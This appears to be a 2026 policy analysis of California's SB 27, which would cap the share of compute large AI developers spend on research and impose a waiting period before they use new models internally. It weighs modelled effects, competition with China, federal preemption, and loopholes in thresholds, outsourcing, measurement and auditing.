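A waiting period is meant to slow the feedback loop in which better models speed up research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". He has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days.

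In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested both versions in the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI could advance once it automates research. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

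How much worse depends on how fast models are improving. If a model's usefulness for research doubles every three months, as the multiplier in TasteVal has done since December 2025, a developer that waits 14 days works with a model about 90% as useful as its newest one. The figure falls to 63% after 60 days and about 13% after nine months. Models come out in steps, so the loss at any moment could be larger or smaller. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had tentatively suggested a wait of nine months. Depending on how the blank in the bill is filled, the wait could be a minor inconvenience or a severe restriction.

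If improvement slowed to one doubling a year, the same nine-month wait would leave the developer with a model about 60% as useful as its newest. A waiting period therefore has the most effect when AI is accelerating its own development, while a share cap has its full effect from the first day. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, November 2026) recommends combining the two for this reason. It supports either one alone if only that one is politically feasible, with a slight preference for the cap.

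### The case for the bill

Supporters argue that developers can't slow down on their own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at Becker's press conference, said companies neglect basic safety practices because they are unwilling to risk falling behind. A cap on all the large developers would remove part of that pressure, because each company would know that its main American rivals had to obey it too.

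In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that developers had to slow down so that work on risks could keep up. He thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists among them a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human help. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic. The second essay came out a week before SB 27, so it is not an endorsement of the bill.

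The AI Futures Project supports similar mechanisms but wants them to lead to something stricter. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown with China. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead. He and his colleagues see SB 27 mainly as a way to gain time to reach such an agreement. They estimate "quite optimistically" that it would add a year or so.

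Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is more ambivalent. In *RTFB* (2026), he endorses SB 27 but says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now accepts that risk because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

His argument depends heavily on that forecast. If AI systems were still many years from doing research without people, California could wait for better methods of measuring compute, and a crude cap would delay useful models for little benefit. If they might do so in 2027, waiting would mean acting only after they had started. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project says the timing is very uncertain but considers 2027 possible. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, which makes that concern reasonable, though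 doubling the speed is still far from doing the research without people.

### Competition with China

According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, the Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions on AI could hurt American competitiveness. That argument predates SB 27 but applies to it, because the bill would slow American developers without restricting Chinese ones.

Parrack (2026) replies in Forethought's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments. The US could therefore speed up again when it needed to, because a share cap would let it keep its chips.

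The American advantage in research compute would shrink, however. If both countries now use the same share of their compute for research and American developers halve theirs, the advantage would fall from nine to one to 4.5 to one. Cutting the American share from 64% to 15% would reduce it to about two to one. These ratios assume that China continues as before and that the cap affects all American research.

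The national ratio also overstates the lead of any one company. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly more than OpenAI's 1.74 million. If the Chinese government had devoted all of them to a single project, that project would have had more research compute than OpenAI even without a cap, and a 25% cap would have left OpenAI with about 435,000 for research. Most Chinese chips are in use for other work and belong to many companies, so pooling them would be very disruptive. But the possibility is a stronger reason for concern about SB 27 than the national totals suggest.

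Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American developers would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to imitate and fewer new methods to steal. That probably holds for companies that follow the frontier closely. The effect would be weaker if China developed its own methods, and a longer slowdown would give it more time to do so.

### Federal and industry objections

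Congress could override the bill. A bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would suspend state laws on model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft's own requirements, which include safety frameworks and incident reports, closely follow those of California's SB 53 and similar laws elsewhere. Replacing SB 27 with these requirements would keep some transparency but remove the limit on research compute.

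In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a stricter federal bill, which would pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress and noted that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, including those from Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The Justice Department also has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

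Industry employees have been more receptive to SB 27 than one might expect. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI welcomed it and its companion AB 1, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hoped his company would support them. An OpenAI employee known as roon had mixed feelings about SB 27 because he worries about caps set as a fraction of compute. Newsweek reports that Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that governments would need to define the safe frontier in law in 2027, but that is not support for SB 27's cap. The bill's limits apply only to large companies, so it is a poor fit for some critics' complaint that AI laws help large companies shut out small ones.

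Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that many people want to pace AI but few have said how, and he considers many of the available mechanisms flawed. He still expects governments to try, and fears they will adopt a bad version if nobody prepares a better one.

Limiting research may also be unnecessary if the aim is more safety work. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modelled a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In one version, full-speed development had a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research early lowered this to 51%, within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also cut capability research. When the initial chance was 25%, the same shift lowered it to 14%. If that is right, the minimum safety share that the Office of Emergency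 Services could set might achieve most of what the cap would.

These probabilities are a model's assumptions and outputs, not forecasts. The result also depends on how much safety research can achieve with extra compute, and on how long the regulator allows progress to be delayed. The result is least convincing to people like Lifland, who believe that making AI safe depends more on having many years to work on it than on having more chips.

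### Smaller models and outside companies

Lifland and colleagues are enthusiastic about SB 27 but also give the most detailed list of its flaws. Their greatest concern is that the cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could train a new model just below that threshold and use it for research immediately. They think such a model could already outperform the older, larger models that developers could use after a waiting period of several months.

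A rough calculation suggests that this depends on the size of the older models. If methods improve tenfold a year, a new model of 10²⁵ FLOP matches a nine-month-old model of

10²⁵ × 10^(9/12) ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

At that rate, the small model would need about 20 months of progress to match one trained with as much compute as Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP), or a year if methods improved fiftyfold. The exemption would therefore undermine a long wait more than a short one. Distillation could make the exemption much more harmful, because a small model distilled from the newest large one can be far better than its own training compute suggests. The bill would have to specify whether distilling a large model counts as a forbidden use of it.

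The exemption could weaken the cap even more. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough research compute for about 16,000 experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP a year. If work on models that small didn't count as frontier research, most of the company's experiments could fall outside the limit. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

The $1 billion condition has a similar gap because it counts only research on models above 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that shifted enough spending to smaller models would no longer be a very large frontier developer, so the cap would not apply to it.

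A developer could also let others do the research. It is allowed to sell access to a new model during the waiting period, and a start-up that buys access can use the model for AI research from the first day without that work counting towards the developer's cap. If the developer then hired the start-up's staff or licensed its results, it would get much of the benefit. Extending the waiting period to customers would prevent this but would keep every new model from the public for months. A narrower rule could apply the cap to research that a developer commissions or buys, though informal exchanges of ideas would still be hard to police.

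### Choosing the measure

SB 27 counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. An H100 can perform twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. Suppose that a developer uses half its identical chips for research with 16-bit numbers and half to serve customers with 8-bit numbers, at the same utilisation. Research then takes up 50% of the chips' time but only

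1 ÷ (1 + 2) ≈ 33%

of the operations. Under a 25% cap, the company could use 40% of its chips for research, since

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 2 × 0.6) = 25%.

A company with several types of chip has more room for such choices, because it can also assign the lowest-scoring chips to research. A company with only one type would have to make larger real cuts to report the same percentage, so the limit would be unfair as well as ineffective.

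The state could require everyone to use the same measure. Larsen and Dean propose counting the hours each chip works and weighting them by the chip's quality, using published conversion ratios. Number formats would then not affect the result, but someone would still have to decide how many H100-equivalents a Google or Amazon chip is worth for a given kind of work.

Even with a common unit, the limit needs a definition of research. Larsen and Dean would count all work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Otherwise, a company could relabel a good part of its research as safety work. They concede that there are many borderline cases.

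### Eighteen months without an independent check

The cap would start on 1 April 2027, but independent verification of the reports would not start until 18 months later, on 1 October 2028. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit developers itself. A fleet that quadruples every year would be eight times as large by the time verification starts.

Larsen and Dean describe what an audit could look like. The company would log every job on its chips with the user, the type of chip, the model and the hours. People and AI classifiers would sort the jobs, a third party would verify the totals, and the company would publish them, perhaps every two weeks. It would also publish descriptions of about 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of that compute really went to capabilities research,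 the chance of drawing at least one such project would be

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

That helps only if the description reveals the project. Larsen and Dean do not consider their basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown that companies have strong reasons to evade. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with further measures. They propose that companies start making such disclosures voluntarily, so that auditors can practise before the law requires an accurate answer.

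For each day of violation, a company could be fined up to $1 million or an unspecified percentage of its global annual revenue, whichever is greater. Anthropic had revenue of about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so it could easily afford the first amount. One per cent of a year's revenue at that rate would be more than $300 million for each day of violation, which is more than three times its daily revenue. Only the Attorney General could bring a case, and there are no criminal penalties.

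April 2027 is also a very early start date for a bill introduced in December. California laws usually take effect the following January. Moses explains that an earlier date requires special steps such as an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote. The governor has to agree too. In 2024 both chambers passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His successor, Xavier Becerra, would decide on SB 27.

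Lifland and colleagues fear that even April may be too late, because their median forecasts for an AI that surpasses human AI researchers fall between May and late 2027. If the bill passed without an early start, the cap would begin in January 2028. By then, a developer whose compute quadrupled every year would have almost three times as much as it had in April.
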